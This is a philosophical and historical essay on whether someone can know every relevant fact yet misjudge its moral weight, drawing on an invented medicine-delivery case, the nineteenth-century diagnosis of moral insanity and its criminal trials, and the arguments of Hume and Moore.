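# Knowing every relevant fact and misjudging its moral weight

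## What it means to know the facts and misjudge their weight

Moral philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and doctors have had to ask whether someone can know everything about a situation and still be wrong about how much each part of it matters. Nineteenth-century doctors answered yes when they diagnosed "moral insanity", a disorder of feeling and conduct, in people whose intellect seemed sound. Researchers now ask a similar question about AI systems, which can score well on tests of ability and still misjudge what matters. The question is easy to muddle because knowledge, judgement and motive normally go together, and observers can rarely tell from a bad act which of them was at fault.

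An invented case helps separate knowing the facts from judging their weight. Irene and Paul manage deliveries for a company that supplies medicines to people at home. A van with one patient's painkillers can leave tonight or tomorrow morning. Waiting saves the company 2,000 pounds and leaves the patient in severe pain overnight. Irene and Paul have read the same file on the delivery, and both can recite every fact in it. When a colleague asks them to divide 100 points of importance between the pain and the money, Irene gives the pain 90 points and Paul gives it 10. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, set language models a similar task with the features of moral dilemmas.

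The two managers have the same factual understanding, meaning that both know the situation and what will follow from each choice, described without moral words. The pain and the saving are the morally relevant features, the facts that count for or against sending the van tonight. Irene and Paul disagree about moral weight, which is how strongly each feature counts compared with the others. They therefore reach opposite verdicts, or overall judgements of what ought to be done. Someone has moral concern when what they judge to matter also moves them, in feeling or in action. If Irene is right about the pain, Paul can state that the patient will suffer but lacks appreciation of that fact, which is a grasp of what it means and how much it matters. (Law and medicine use "appreciation" more narrowly.) Some writers also use "moral weight" in a different sense, for how much a being's interests count,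 such as a hen's compared with a human's.

The points are only a convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes the weight of a reason as "how much something directly matters", and notes that whether weights take exact numbers is controversial. In one of its examples, a person who has promised to meet a friend at a café passes a child in a burning building. The child's life gets 100 units and the promise 25, but the example only needs the life to outweigh the promise. Philosophers known as holists hold that weight also varies with circumstances. They think another person's need for help is a stronger reason to help when nobody else is around, and a weaker one when the person is to blame for the trouble. Paul's 10 points are therefore a judgement about this pain, on this night, weighed against this saving, and his views about pain in general might be quite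 ordinary.

### Five steps from the facts to the act

Five steps lie between the file and the van. A manager has to know the facts, see which are relevant, weigh them, reach a verdict, and be moved to act on it. People often do all this at once and without words, so the order is more logical than chronological.

Psychologists have a similar scheme. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* summarises James Rest's 1986 model, which has four components: sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. Sensitivity covers both recognising that a moral problem exists and understanding the chain of cause and effect that harms someone, while judgement means deciding which action is most justifiable. These categories are too coarse here. A person may understand the causes and effects but see no moral problem in them. They may also choose the wrong action, either because they gave the facts the wrong weights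 or because they weighed them correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

Suppose the van stays in the depot overnight. Someone watching the depot can't tell why. A colleague can learn more by questioning the manager, whose answers will differ depending on the kind of failure.

| Failure | Can state the pain | Counts it as a reason | Points for the pain | Says the van ought to go | Feels any pull to send it |
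|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | no | no | none | no | no |
| Missed relevance | yes | no | none | no | no |
| Misweighting | yes | yes | 10 | no | no |
| Faulty verdict | yes | yes | 90 | no | no |
| Indifference | yes | yes | 90 | yes | no |
| Weakness of will | yes | yes | 90 | yes | yes |

Ignorance is the easiest of these to recognise because information corrects it. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, describes a woman who spoons cyanide into a man's coffee, believing it is sugar. If someone told her what was in the spoon, she would stop, assuming she doesn't want to poison him. A manager whose copy of the file lacked the page about the pain would be in the same position.

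Someone who misses a fact's relevance needs to pay attention to it more than he needs information. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, points out that seeing a wrong deed does not entail seeing its wrongness, and that even a dog can see such a deed. In one of his examples, we watch a man receive change for a hundred-dollar bill, then hear him tell someone who needs a small loan that he has no more cash. We hear the lie but may not perceive that it is wrong. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), could tell which facts were relevant. In occupied Paris, he had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French in England. He treated the claims of each as important to his situation, but not eating French cheese or wearing a uniform. A manager who misses the relevance of the pain treats it like the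 van's registration number. If a colleague says "but she will be in agony", he may well answer that he had not thought of it like that and change his mind, whereas Paul would answer that he had already counted it.

Paul has counted the pain, which distinguishes misweighting it from missing its relevance. If the points are proportions and the importance of money rises in step with the amount, Irene's split makes the night of pain nine times as important as 2,000 pounds. She would therefore send the van even if waiting saved anything up to 18,000 pounds. Paul's split makes the pain one ninth as important as 2,000 pounds, or equivalent to about 222 pounds, so he would send the van too if waiting saved only 200. The pain does affect his verdict, though he seems to value it far too little. For someone who had missed its relevance, no change in the saving would bring the pain into their reasoning.

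Experimenters have measured prices of this kind with real money and real pain. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful electric shocks given to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. They also varied whether people were choosing to pay for fewer shocks or to profit from more. They fitted models to the choices to estimate the relative value each person put on pain and money, and found that harm to the stranger outweighed harm to oneself. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) found that people gave more weight to harm to themselves than to a gain for someone else, and they describe altruism as embedded in an egoistic bias that depends on context. So a price measured in one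 kind of choice may not carry over to another. Also, what people pay depends both on what they judge to matter and on how far they are moved by it, so a low price could reflect a low weight or a lack of concern. Asking for points avoids that problem but raises another, since Crockett and colleagues cite evidence that hypothetical judgements predict actual behaviour poorly.

A faulty verdict shows up as an inconsistency in what the manager says. The simplest principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account is that an option is permissible just when the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative. A manager who gives the pain 90 and the money 10, and then calls waiting permissible, has broken that principle. He may have followed a different one, though. Some philosophers hold that a reason has two weights, one for how well it justifies an act and another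 for how strongly it requires the act. Suppose someone could save a child only by suffering severe burns. Avoiding the burns might have a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. Standing by is then permissible, because its justifying weight of 500 exceeds the requiring weight of 100 for the rescue. The rescue is also permissible, because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the requiring weight of 5 for avoiding the burns, and it is still the better act. So we can't tell whether someone has drawn the wrong conclusion from the right weights until we know how that person thinks weights combine. This defence would not help the manager much, because it seems unlikely that saving a company 2,000 pounds has nearly as much justifying weight as escaping severe burns.

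Indifferent and weak-willed people have both judged correctly what they ought to do. Harman defines an akratic, or weak-willed, act as one done in the belief that one should act differently. The weak-willed manager thinks that the van ought to go and wants it to go, but he dreads the argument with the finance director. The indifferent manager agrees that it ought to go but feels nothing about it. Some philosophers doubt that such a person could exist. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it, so a strict internalist would say that the indifferent manager does not mean what she says. Michael Smith's weaker version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that she could exist, but only if she is practically irrational.

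### Two readings of "every relevant fact"

Much of the puzzle about an agent who knows every relevant fact comes from confusing two readings of "every relevant fact". On one reading, the relevant facts include facts about moral weight, such as the fact that a night of severe pain matters more than 2,000 pounds, so anyone who knows them all already has the weights right. An agent who knows every relevant fact and misjudges their weight is then impossible by definition, and no observation of real people could count for or against this.

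Suppose instead that only non-moral facts count, such as how long the pain will last, how intense it will be, and what the delay saves. The definition then leaves open whether someone who knows all these facts can still weigh them wrongly, as Paul does. From here on, "every relevant fact" means every relevant non-moral fact, and an agent can know these facts without knowing that they are relevant. The agents in Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse* (2017) know the features that make their actions wrong without knowing that these features make them wrong. For example, an employer named Ayn knows what she demands of her workers and how it affects their well-being, but she doesn't know that it is wrong to demand so much.

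The line between moral and non-moral facts is not always sharp. Words such as "callous" and "brave" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. If Paul cannot see that leaving the patient until morning would be callous, it is debatable whether he has missed a fact or made a poor moral judgement. The file contains no such words, which avoids this problem.

Harman discusses a historical case that fits the second reading well. Gideon Rosen, whom she is criticising, imagined an ancient slaveholder in a society where slaves were captives taken in battle. Everyone there thought it was awful to be a slave, but nobody thought slaves were inferior by nature. Because the practice did not depend on any false belief about the slaves, Harman says it is plausible that a person could know all the non-moral facts and still think this slavery permissible.

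Rosen holds that such a man is blameless. He argues that beliefs are not voluntary, and that we can blame people for ignorance only if they have neglected something they should have done, such as asking questions or stopping to think. The slaveholder has neglected nothing like this. Harman replies that we are obliged to believe the moral truths relevant to our actions, however carefully we manage our opinions. Alvarez and Littlejohn agree with her, arguing that innocent mistakes about non-moral facts excuse people in a way that moral mistakes do not. This dispute explains why it matters whether Paul was ignorant or gave the pain too little weight. It does less to show that people really do know all the facts and misjudge their weight, because both sides assume this in their examples rather than giving evidence for it.

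### Three questions to ask of any case

Someone who seems to misjudge the weight of the facts may not have grasped them all. In Harman's own example, a ruthless businessman has thought hard about the ethics of business, argued the matter out with his brother, and concluded that practices which are in fact reprehensible are merely aggressive. But part of his reasoning is that the economy does better overall when companies maximise profits. If that economic claim is false, he has got a non-moral fact wrong, however seriously he thought about it. Paul may lack a different kind of knowledge. He can repeat the words "severe pain", but he may have little idea what such a night is like. If so, part of what looks like misweighting is ignorance.

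Whether the failure was one of weight or of concern is harder to tell than the table suggests. Harman draws on Nomy Arpaly's view that an act is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what is in fact morally significant. She extends this view to beliefs, arguing that believing an act wrong because of some consideration is itself a way of caring about that consideration. If she is right, Paul's 10 points are themselves a lack of concern for the patient, not the result of a separate fault of judgement. Aristotle also linked judgement closely to concern. He held that people with poor motives do not see their situation correctly, so cowards overestimate dangers and the rash underestimate them. Even so, a manager who gives the pain 10 points and one who gives it 90 but feels nothing would need different remedies, which is a reason to keep the question open in each case.

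A high score for the pain would not show that Paul understands its moral weight either, since he could copy Irene's answer or guess what an ethics committee would like to hear. He would then show moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, but not moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The same caution applies to AI systems, because a capability test measures what a system can do but not what it tends to do.

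Whether a weight is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists morality, prudence and etiquette among the "normative perspectives". Each produces verdicts from a set of considerations, and the verdicts can conflict. Paul's 10 points might be about right for someone whose only task was to protect the company's accounts. Moral theories also disagree among themselves. Some hold that breaking a promise matters in itself, but Harman notes that it does not if utilitarianism is true. Prevailing opinion can't be the standard, because the ancient slaveholder would easily meet it. The managers' case is less troublesome than most, because a utilitarian and a believer in duties to patients would probably both side with Irene. The utilitarian might hesitate if the 2,000 pounds were going to buy relief for several other patients, but that would be a further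 fact, and the file would have to include it.

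## Moral insanity, the diagnosis that left the intellect intact

The English physician James Cowles Prichard and other doctors diagnosed moral insanity in real patients, unlike the imaginary ancient slaveholder and two delivery managers. If the doctors described them correctly, some of these patients may have known the facts of their situation and misjudged how much those facts mattered. Whether they did depends on how good the evidence was that their intellect was intact, and on what had gone wrong instead.

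The diagnosis was new because most educated people thought of madness as a kind of mistake, so someone who made no mistakes could not be mad. The philosopher John Locke had held that mad people reason correctly from false premises, so that a man who believes he is made of glass sensibly takes care not to break. English law was stricter, and *Moral insanity and psychological disorder* (Jones, 2017) quotes the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who thought insanity excused only a person "totally deprived of the use of reason".

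### From Pinel to Prichard

The French physician Philippe Pinel broke with this view in 1801 when he described *manie sans délire*, or mania without delusion, whose sufferers flew into blind and bloody rages but showed no change in their understanding. His pupil Jean-Étienne Esquirol developed the related idea of monomania, a disorder confined to one belief or impulse in a mind that otherwise seemed normal. Jones argues that such diagnoses appealed to doctors who wanted to escape the low-status work of running madhouses, because only an expert could detect a hidden disorder and the criminal courts needed experts. That motive is a reason to read the doctors' testimony with some care, though it doesn't make the testimony false.

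Prichard seems to have had little interest in promoting his profession. *J C Prichard's Concept of Moral Insanity* (Augstein, 1996) portrays him as a pious Bristol doctor who cared far more about defending the soul against materialists. He introduced moral insanity in an encyclopaedia article of 1833 and set it out fully in *A Treatise on Insanity* in 1835. He defined it as a morbid perversion of the feelings, affections, temper, habits and natural impulses "without any remarkable disorder or defect of the intellect", and in particular without delusion or hallucination. Pinel had described violent people, but many of Prichard's cases were merely impossible to live with. He wrote that they could talk shrewdly on any subject but could not behave decently in everyday life.

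The name misleads modern readers. *A Note on Moral Insanity and Psychopathic Disorders* (Whitlock, 1982) explains that "moral" had three senses at the time. It could mean psychological, emotional as opposed to intellectual, or ethical. The psychological sense appears in "moral treatment", which replaced earlier doctors' bleeding and chains with pleasant surroundings and respectful conversation. Prichard mostly meant emotional. His category included people with causeless dejection, who might have had no mistaken opinions about right and wrong. The diagnosis therefore did not by itself indicate that a patient misjudged moral weight. Ethics was relevant only when a patient's disordered feelings changed how he treated other people.

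Doctors could imagine a disease of the feelings alone because many already thought of the mind as a set of separate powers, or faculties, such as understanding, will and affection. Moral treatment depended on the same belief, since the doctor hoped to reach the healthy part of the patient's mind and help it regain control. Jones thinks this faculty psychology shaped the French idea of monomania more than Prichard's diagnosis, which treated the whole character as altered. But Prichard had learned a Scottish version of faculty psychology as a student in Edinburgh, and he still needed some way to separate feeling from understanding.

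In 1822 Prichard had used the doctrine to argue that neither feeling nor reason could fall ill, because both belonged to the immaterial mind. By 1835 he thought that both could. Augstein traces the change to his reading. French anatomists were linking insanity to damage in particular parts of the brain, and phrenologists, who read character from the bumps of the skull, seemed to be placing the soul there too. A group of German doctors around Christian Friedrich Nasse offered Prichard an alternative. They held that diseases of the heart, liver or stomach could disturb the emotions and leave reasoning almost untouched. Prichard quoted with approval one of them, Maximilian Jacobi, who wrote that a melancholic person has sad ideas because he is ill, rather than falling ill because of them. Prichard still thought that physical causes could affect judgement only indirectly. He had religious and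 theoretical reasons to expect an intact intellect before he examined anyone, though this doesn't show that he was wrong about his patients.

### Prichard's patients

One of Prichard's cases came from his Bristol colleague John Addington Symonds. After recovering from a severe concussion, a gentleman became fickle, suspicious and more extravagant than ever. He advertised property for sale although he knew it was entailed (legally reserved for his heirs). He began large alterations to his house but suddenly left before the builders had finished. His young son had to run the household on whatever rents he could collect. Symonds could find no "positive intellectual error" but still signed the certificate declaring the man insane.

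The gentleman knew about the entail and presumably knew that his family had to eat, so he may have given these facts far too little weight. But Symonds had checked only that the man believed nothing impossible or contrary to the general opinion of mankind. Someone could pass that test and still miscalculate his debts, or fail to foresee what would happen at home after he left. Being free of delusions requires much less than knowing every relevant fact, and the doctors who diagnosed moral insanity usually established only that their patients had no delusions.

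Whitlock, a psychiatrist, rediagnosed the patients from the original case descriptions. Of Pinel's three examples, he thought that one man, violent and impulsive since childhood, would now count as an aggressive psychopath. Another probably had temporal lobe epilepsy and the third mania. Prichard's patients seemed to include people with mania, manic-depressive illness, epilepsy and obsessional neurosis, two with possible schizophrenia, and a man of 46 with early dementia. By Prichard's own account, most had been notably respectable before they fell ill. He praised one for his warm affections and another for her steady and industrious nature. Only one, probably manic, was aggressive. He assaulted a local clergyman and later recovered completely.

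Diagnosing people from short descriptions a century and a half later is partly guesswork. But Prichard himself described the patients' good characters, which makes it hard to maintain the common claim that he discovered psychopathy, a condition that usually appears early in life and does not clear up in a few months. Whitlock found one passage that gives the claim some support. In 1847 Prichard suggested that many people notorious for lifelong depravity might really be cases of "moral madness", but he added that he hardly expected anything practical to come of the idea.

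These diagnoses also affect what we can learn from the cases about knowledge and moral weight. Pinel's epileptic patient knew that he became violent during his attacks and warned people to keep away from him. He understood the danger and gave it its proper weight, but he lost control of himself. Mania is more ambiguous because people in a manic state often overestimate their wealth and prospects, which is a factual mistake.

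### Four trials

The new diagnoses reached the public through the criminal courts, where doctors had to tell a jury what was and was not wrong with a defendant's mind.

In 1840, 18-year-old Edward Oxford fired pistols at Queen Victoria as she rode in her carriage. John Conolly, a leading asylum doctor, testified at Oxford's trial for treason, based on an interview with him in Newgate prison. Conolly described "an apparent incapacity to comprehend moral obligations" and no sense of how serious the offence was, which sounds like a failure of appreciation. By his account, though, Oxford's intellect was also far from sound. He reported "a total inability to reason", thought Oxford could not take in the prospect of his own execution, and compared him to imbeciles who set fire to buildings for fun. Another doctor, Chowne, did speak of moral insanity, which he identified by a propensity to act without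 adequate motive. His argument was nearly circular, because the motiveless shooting was much of the evidence for the illness that explained it. The court accepted that Oxford was insane.

Three years later Daniel M'Naghten tried to kill the prime minister, Robert Peel, but instead shot dead Peel's secretary, Edward Drummond. The prosecution pointed out that M'Naghten had planned the attack, paid his rent and invoiced his customers. Edward Thomas Monro of Bethlem Hospital replied that a person could be mad on one point and still be an excellent arithmetician, and that he had known many lunatics who kept accurate accounts. Alexander Cockburn, for the defence, told the jury that partial insanity could derange the "moral senses and affections".

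The defence also alleged delusion. M'Naghten said the Tories were persecuting him, and the doctors who questioned him believed he was sincere. If so, he was wrong about a non-moral fact that bore directly on what he did. A man who thinks the governing party is persecuting him may weigh his own safety against another person's life much as his neighbours would in the same position. The jury's verdict of insanity is therefore little evidence of how someone judges when he has the facts right. The verdict caused an outcry, and the Queen complained to Peel that both Oxford and M'Naghten had been "perfectly conscious and aware of what they did". The judges' answers to questions from the House of Lords became the M'Naghten Rules, which tied the insanity defence to a defect of reason.

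George Victor Townley, aged 25, killed Elizabeth Goodwin in 1863, some days after she broke off their engagement. He stabbed her in the neck, then stayed with her as she died, tried to stem the bleeding, and told everyone there that he had killed her and would do it again. Forbes Winslow, who had given evidence for M'Naghten, interviewed him twice for the defence. Townley told him that Goodwin was in effect his property, that he had taken it back by killing her, and that nobody had a right to judge him. Winslow conceded that Townley knew he had broken the law, but called his moral sense "more vitiated than in any man I ever saw".

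Of the four defendants, Townley comes closest to someone who knows the facts and misjudges their moral weight. He knew what the knife would do and that using it was against the law. His central error, the belief that a man can own the woman he was going to marry, is a moral one, much like the ancient slaveholder's. He isn't a perfect example, because he also believed, perhaps falsely, that her relatives were conspiring against the marriage.

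John Hitchman, who ran the county asylum in Derby, interviewed Townley for two hours at the request of the defence and formed much the same impression as Winslow. Yet he told Townley's lawyer that he could not call the man insane. He thought Townley had a feeble intellect and strong emotions, but observed that hundreds of people who managed all the duties of social life held equally absurd theories about responsibility. Hitchman could therefore accept nearly everything Winslow reported about Townley's moral judgement and still deny that it was a symptom of illness. Winslow needed to show both that Townley's moral judgement was wrong and that he was ill.

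The jury took five minutes to convict Townley. When the Home Secretary halted the execution and sent him to Bethlem for examination, newspapers accused his wealthy family of buying medical evidence. The examiners found him sane, and he returned to prison with a sentence of hard labour for life. He killed himself there by jumping from a balcony, and the inquest jury decided that his mind had been unsound.

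The American case was less clear-cut. Charles Guiteau, a failed lawyer and preacher, shot President James Garfield in Washington in July 1881, and Garfield died that September. Guiteau thought he had helped win the election and deserved a diplomatic post, and at his trial he said God had inspired him to remove the president. Edward Spitzka, a New York neurologist, testified that Guiteau was insane. Spitzka called him a moral monstrosity but considered a tendency to delusion the main feature of his insanity. John Gray, head of the state asylum at Utica, who did not believe in moral insanity at all, testified that Guiteau was sane. The jury convicted Guiteau in January 1882, and he was hanged in June.

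If Guiteau believed his instructions came from God, he resembles M'Naghten, and his intellect was not intact. If he made them up, he may have understood what he was doing and killed out of wounded vanity, but then it is hard to say in what sense he was ill. Doctors also disagreed about whether moral insanity existed. *Moral Insanity*, an unsigned note of May 1882 from the *Chicago Medical Review*, accused a small circle of American asylum superintendents of denying the condition "more in obedience to popular clamor than for any scientific reason".

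### Maudsley's comparison with colour-blindness

Henry Maudsley, one of the best-known English psychiatrists of the period, thought a mind could fail in this one respect. In *Responsibility in Mental Disease* (1874), he suggested that a few people are born without a moral sense, just as some cannot tell certain colours apart and others cannot tell one tune from another.

The comparison makes the diagnosis easier to believe. A colour-blind man may see the shape and position of every apple on a tree, and he can learn from other people which ones are red. Someone without a moral sense could likewise know exactly what a blow will do to a child, and repeat from hearsay that hitting children is wrong. But we can test colour vision separately from the rest of a person's behaviour. Doctors in the 1870s had no such test for the moral sense, and inferred that it was missing largely from the conduct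 they wanted to explain. Blindness is also a poor model for some moral failures. Paul, in the delivery case, counts the patient's pain but gives it only 10 points. Maudsley's comparison better fits someone who misses the relevance of the pain altogether.

An 1867 murder shows how hard the diagnosis is to apply. Frederick Baker, a 24-year-old clerk, killed and dismembered eight-year-old Fanny Adams during his working day, and wrote in his diary, "Killed a little girl; it was fine and hot". Maudsley took the quiet ferocity of the crime and Baker's calm afterwards as signs of an "insane organisation". The diary entry gives the killing and the weather equal weight, as a person without a moral sense might. But nine words are weak evidence of what he thought, and Baker claimed to be innocent, which suggests he knew very well how others would regard the killing.

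Maudsley's own patients fit the comparison badly, because they had once had a moral sense and many would go on to lose their intellect as well. Whitlock notes that Maudsley generally thought of moral insanity as a change brought on by disease, often an early sign of general paralysis or dementia. The most typical case Maudsley had seen followed attacks of melancholia, and he said such cases commonly ended in dementia.

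### Can one part of the mind fail alone?

Many doctors thought moral insanity was impossible because they regarded thought, feeling and will as aspects of one mind, none of which could fall ill without the others. *On Medico-Legal Evidence in Cases of Insanity*, a lecture to the Medical Society of London, asked whether anyone was justified in distinguishing so sharply between the moral faculties and those of reasoning and judgment. Esquirol, whom Prichard had claimed as an ally, rejected the distinction in 1838. He argued that if the patients' understanding were intact, they would let reason guide them and would see that their principles were false and their actions strange. Since they did not, he concluded that their intelligence must have lost its influence over the will.

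In January 1839 a reviewer of *A Treatise on Insanity, and Other Disorders Affecting the Mind* sided with Esquirol in the *British and Foreign Medical Review*. He noticed that severe cases of moral insanity plainly involved poor judgement and that mild cases shaded gradually into severe ones, so he suspected a smaller defect of the same kind in the mild ones. He also noted that drink made an extravagant patient more extravagant and a morose one dangerous. Since alcohol weakens the mind's control over the feelings, he inferred that weak control had probably helped to cause these peculiarities in the first place.

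His inference about control is plausible, but it concerns self-restraint, which a man can lose without forgetting any facts about his wife and children. Esquirol's argument has the same gap. A patient who cannot see that his principles are false has something wrong with his thinking in a broad sense, but he may still understand what is happening and what will follow from it. So even if the mind is a unity, that would not rule out Paul's kind of error. An objector who finds some weakness of intellect in every patient still has to show that it left the patient ignorant of a relevant fact.

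Other critics relied on the case records. *Medical Jurisprudence, Chemistry and Psychology*, a medical report that rejected the diagnosis, claimed that no fully documented and adjudicated case was free of suspected intellectual disorder. Judging by the four trials, this was fair. *The Responsibility of the Insane* went further and warned that failing to find intellectual disorder does not prove there is none. This is true, and it is a good reason to distrust a diagnosis that depends on finding none. It also makes the doctrine of the mind's unity very hard to test, because its defenders can always suppose a defect too slight to detect.

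C. H. Hughes, a doctor in St Louis, thought the critics were putting theory before observation. His *Moral (Affective) Insanity* (1882) begins with healthy people, who constantly act on impulse and against their better judgement. St Paul confessed to doing this, and nobody thinks he was unable to reason. Disease can also damage one ability and spare another, even if a theory treats the two as inseparable. Some patients with aphasia lose their speech and go on thinking clearly, and Hughes said the French physician Trousseau had refused to believe this only because he held a theory that thought requires words. Critics had also objected that moral insanity often develops into delusion or dementia. Hughes replied that a disease exists at every stage of its course, just as a typhoid patient has a fever before the worst of the illness.

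He put most weight on patients who disapprove of their own impulses and ask other people to restrain them. Some kleptomaniacs and heavy drinkers, he wrote, reason against the impulse, resist it for a time and finally give in. These cases are good evidence that the will can fail while the intellect stays intact, but much weaker evidence that someone can know the facts and misjudge their moral weight. A woman who begs her family to stop her from stealing has judged the theft correctly, as the weak-willed delivery manager judged his own act.

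Hughes needed patients who knew the facts but sincerely misjudged their moral weight. He conceded that the morally insane usually fail to notice how much their character has changed, which he described as an "impaired or lost appreciation" of the transformation. He was happy to call this a small intellectual fault if that would satisfy the critics, and remarked that many sane people also slide into vice without noticing. The concession weakens his case less than it seems to, because a patient could miss this one fact about himself and still know everything about the people he was hurting.

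### Why the diagnosis declined

English courts turned against moral insanity well before doctors did. In January 1864 the editors of the *Journal of Mental Science* quickly published a 47-page pamphlet on Townley, calling Winslow's evidence a "scientific patchwork". They argued that Townley might be depraved but had shown no sign of disease before the killing. Jones finds that defendants in the later nineteenth century still pleaded insanity but did not name moral insanity or monomania. Psychiatrists who wanted a role in criminal justice stopped looking for hidden disorders in individual defendants and turned to biological theories about the "criminal classes" as a whole.

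The diagnosis survived for decades outside the courtroom. In 1891 a reviewer of the psychiatrist Daniel Hack Tuke's book *Prichard and Symonds in Especial Relation to Mental Science* was still writing that nearly all specialists recognised the condition, though lawyers objected to the term. Whitlock attributes the objection to the word "moral", which judges took in its ethical sense. They worried that if wickedness could count as a disease, nobody could tell the disease from ordinary depravity. Workman called the diagnosis a "hapless misnamed creature" in *Moral Insanity*, a paper he read in Toronto in 1882.

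The judges' worry was reasonable, and better terminology would not have removed it. Doctors could recognise moral insanity with some confidence when a respectable person changed suddenly after a stroke or a bout of melancholia, but then they had found a brain disease or a mood disorder and hardly needed the extra label. Without such a change, their only evidence was the person's bad conduct and opinions. The diagnosis lost public support because of this problem and the Townley affair, although no one had shown that moral judgement fails only when the intellect does.

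By the end of the century "moral" meant only "ethical", and doctors had begun to separate moral insanity, which came on after years of respectable life, from "moral imbecility", which people had from birth or early childhood. Parliament included moral imbecility in the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 but left out moral insanity. Whitlock regards moral imbecility as the clearer ancestor of modern psychopathy. People with moral imbecility were supposedly vicious or criminal from an early age, but the definition a royal commission had admired a few years before the Act added that they generally had "some slight limitation of intellect".

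## Do all the facts together settle what matters morally?

The doctors who diagnosed moral insanity could never be sure that a patient's intellect was intact. Philosophers can avoid this problem by supposing that someone knows every non-moral fact and makes no mistake in logic, and then asking whether that person could still misjudge what matters morally. The answer depends on how moral facts are connected with non-moral ones. Paul gives a patient's night of agony 10 points out of 100. If careful thought can show how the moral facts follow from the non-moral ones, he must have reasoned badly or missed something, but if it can't, his reasoning may be faultless.

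### Hume's argument from complete knowledge

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued in four steps that reasoning alone never tells anyone what is right or wrong.

1. Before blaming anyone, we must know every circumstance of the act. We can't decide whether a killer is guilty, for example, until we know whether the dead man attacked him.
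2. Once we know every circumstance, the understanding "has no farther room to operate".
3. The blame comes only after that.
4. The blame therefore comes from something other than the understanding, which Hume takes to be feeling.

Hume compared Oedipus with Nero. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, and Hume regarded this mistake of fact as innocent. Nero knew that he was killing his mother. Hume thought we condemn Nero because we have feelings that flattery and a long career of crime had hardened him against, not because we see some relation that he overlooked. On this account Nero knew all the relevant facts, but it is less clear that he misjudged their weight. Hume wrote that revenge, fear or self-interest "prevailed" over Nero's sense of duty, which suggests that Nero still had one.

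People often blame before they know the facts, so the opening step must mean that they ought to wait. They cannot wait for every circumstance, though, only for material ones, such as whether the dead man was the aggressor, rather than the colour of his coat. Someone has to judge which circumstances are material before the inquiry can end, and that is a judgement of moral relevance. Moral judgement therefore begins while the facts are still being gathered. Hume could reply that feeling also guides the search, which is plausible, but he would need a further argument for it.

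Most of the argument depends on the claim that the understanding has nothing left to work out once we know all the facts. A student can know the lengths of all three sides of a triangle and still have to work out its angles. Perhaps a manager who knows all the facts about a delivery still has to work out how much each one matters. Hume rejected the comparison with geometry, saying that geometers infer unknown relations from known ones, whereas in moral deliberation we must know all the relations beforehand. But his opponents think we still have to infer the moral conclusion, so he needed independent grounds for denying that.

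In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume argues that reason discovers only matters of fact and relations, so if reason could discover vice, vice would have to be one or the other. If we examine a wilful murder, we find motives, passions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its wickedness until we notice our own disapproval. Vice can't be a relation either, because the same relation may hold between things that nobody blames. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows taller than its parent and kills it, much as a child might murder a parent. Hume considers the objection that the sapling has no will, and replies that the murderer's will causes the relation but does not change it.

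This reply is not very convincing. A son who murders his mother knows who she is, intends her death and betrays her trust, and none of this is true of a tree. Hume recognised only four kinds of relation that reason could demonstrate: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. He invited his opponents to name another, and many philosophers today would name the relation of being a reason for something. The patient's agony is a reason for sending the van tonight, while nothing is a reason for a sapling to do anything. Hume would ask what this relation consists in, and its defenders usually answer that nothing simpler explains it. He would find that unsatisfying, but he had not shown that no such relation exists.

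Even if the understanding has no more facts to establish, it does not follow that the moral verdict must come from feeling. To fill this gap, Hume's *Treatise* argues that moral judgements influence what people do, that reason alone never does, and that moral judgements therefore cannot come from reason alone. This argument partly depends on how closely moral judgement is connected to motivation, which motivational internalists and their critics dispute. The claim that reason alone never influences action is also doubtful. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, observes that Hume took reasoning to be concerned only with beliefs, which can be true or false. People also have reasons for acting, and they can respond to those well or badly.

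Hume argued that chains of reasons for acting end in feeling. If we ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If we ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. But if we ask why he hates pain, he can't give any reason. Such chains must end somewhere, but "because it hurts" could also be a good reason that doesn't need another one behind it. In that case, someone who failed to see its force would be missing a reason as well as a feeling.

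### Moore's open question

Hume complained that writers on morality pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how they could deduce one from the other. The English philosopher G. E. Moore also thought that no description of the non-moral facts could define a moral term, but he held that goodness was a real property, not a matter of feeling. In 1903 he argued that goodness was distinct from any natural property, using what became known as the open question argument.

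A person who understands the words "pleasant" and "good" can still wonder whether something pleasant is good. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", that question would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the same argument would work against any other natural definition of "good". Irene and Paul can ask an open question of this kind about the delivery. They agree that waiting will cause a night of agony and save 2,000 pounds, but they can still ask whether the agony matters more.

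The standard reply to Moore is that two terms can refer to the same property without our realizing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* mentions gold, whose atoms contain 79 protons. A jeweller who doesn't know this can still understand the word "gold" and wonder whether gold atoms have 79 protons. His question is open even though being gold and being made of such atoms are the same thing. Moore's test therefore shows that two terms differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same property. Wrongness might be some natural property, such as causing suffering for too little gain, even if many people who understand both terms doubt it.

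If this reply is right, Paul could know that waiting has the property that makes it wrong, or even the property that *is* its wrongness, without knowing that waiting is wrong. Like the jeweller, he would know the fact under one description but not under another, so no further fact would be missing from his file.

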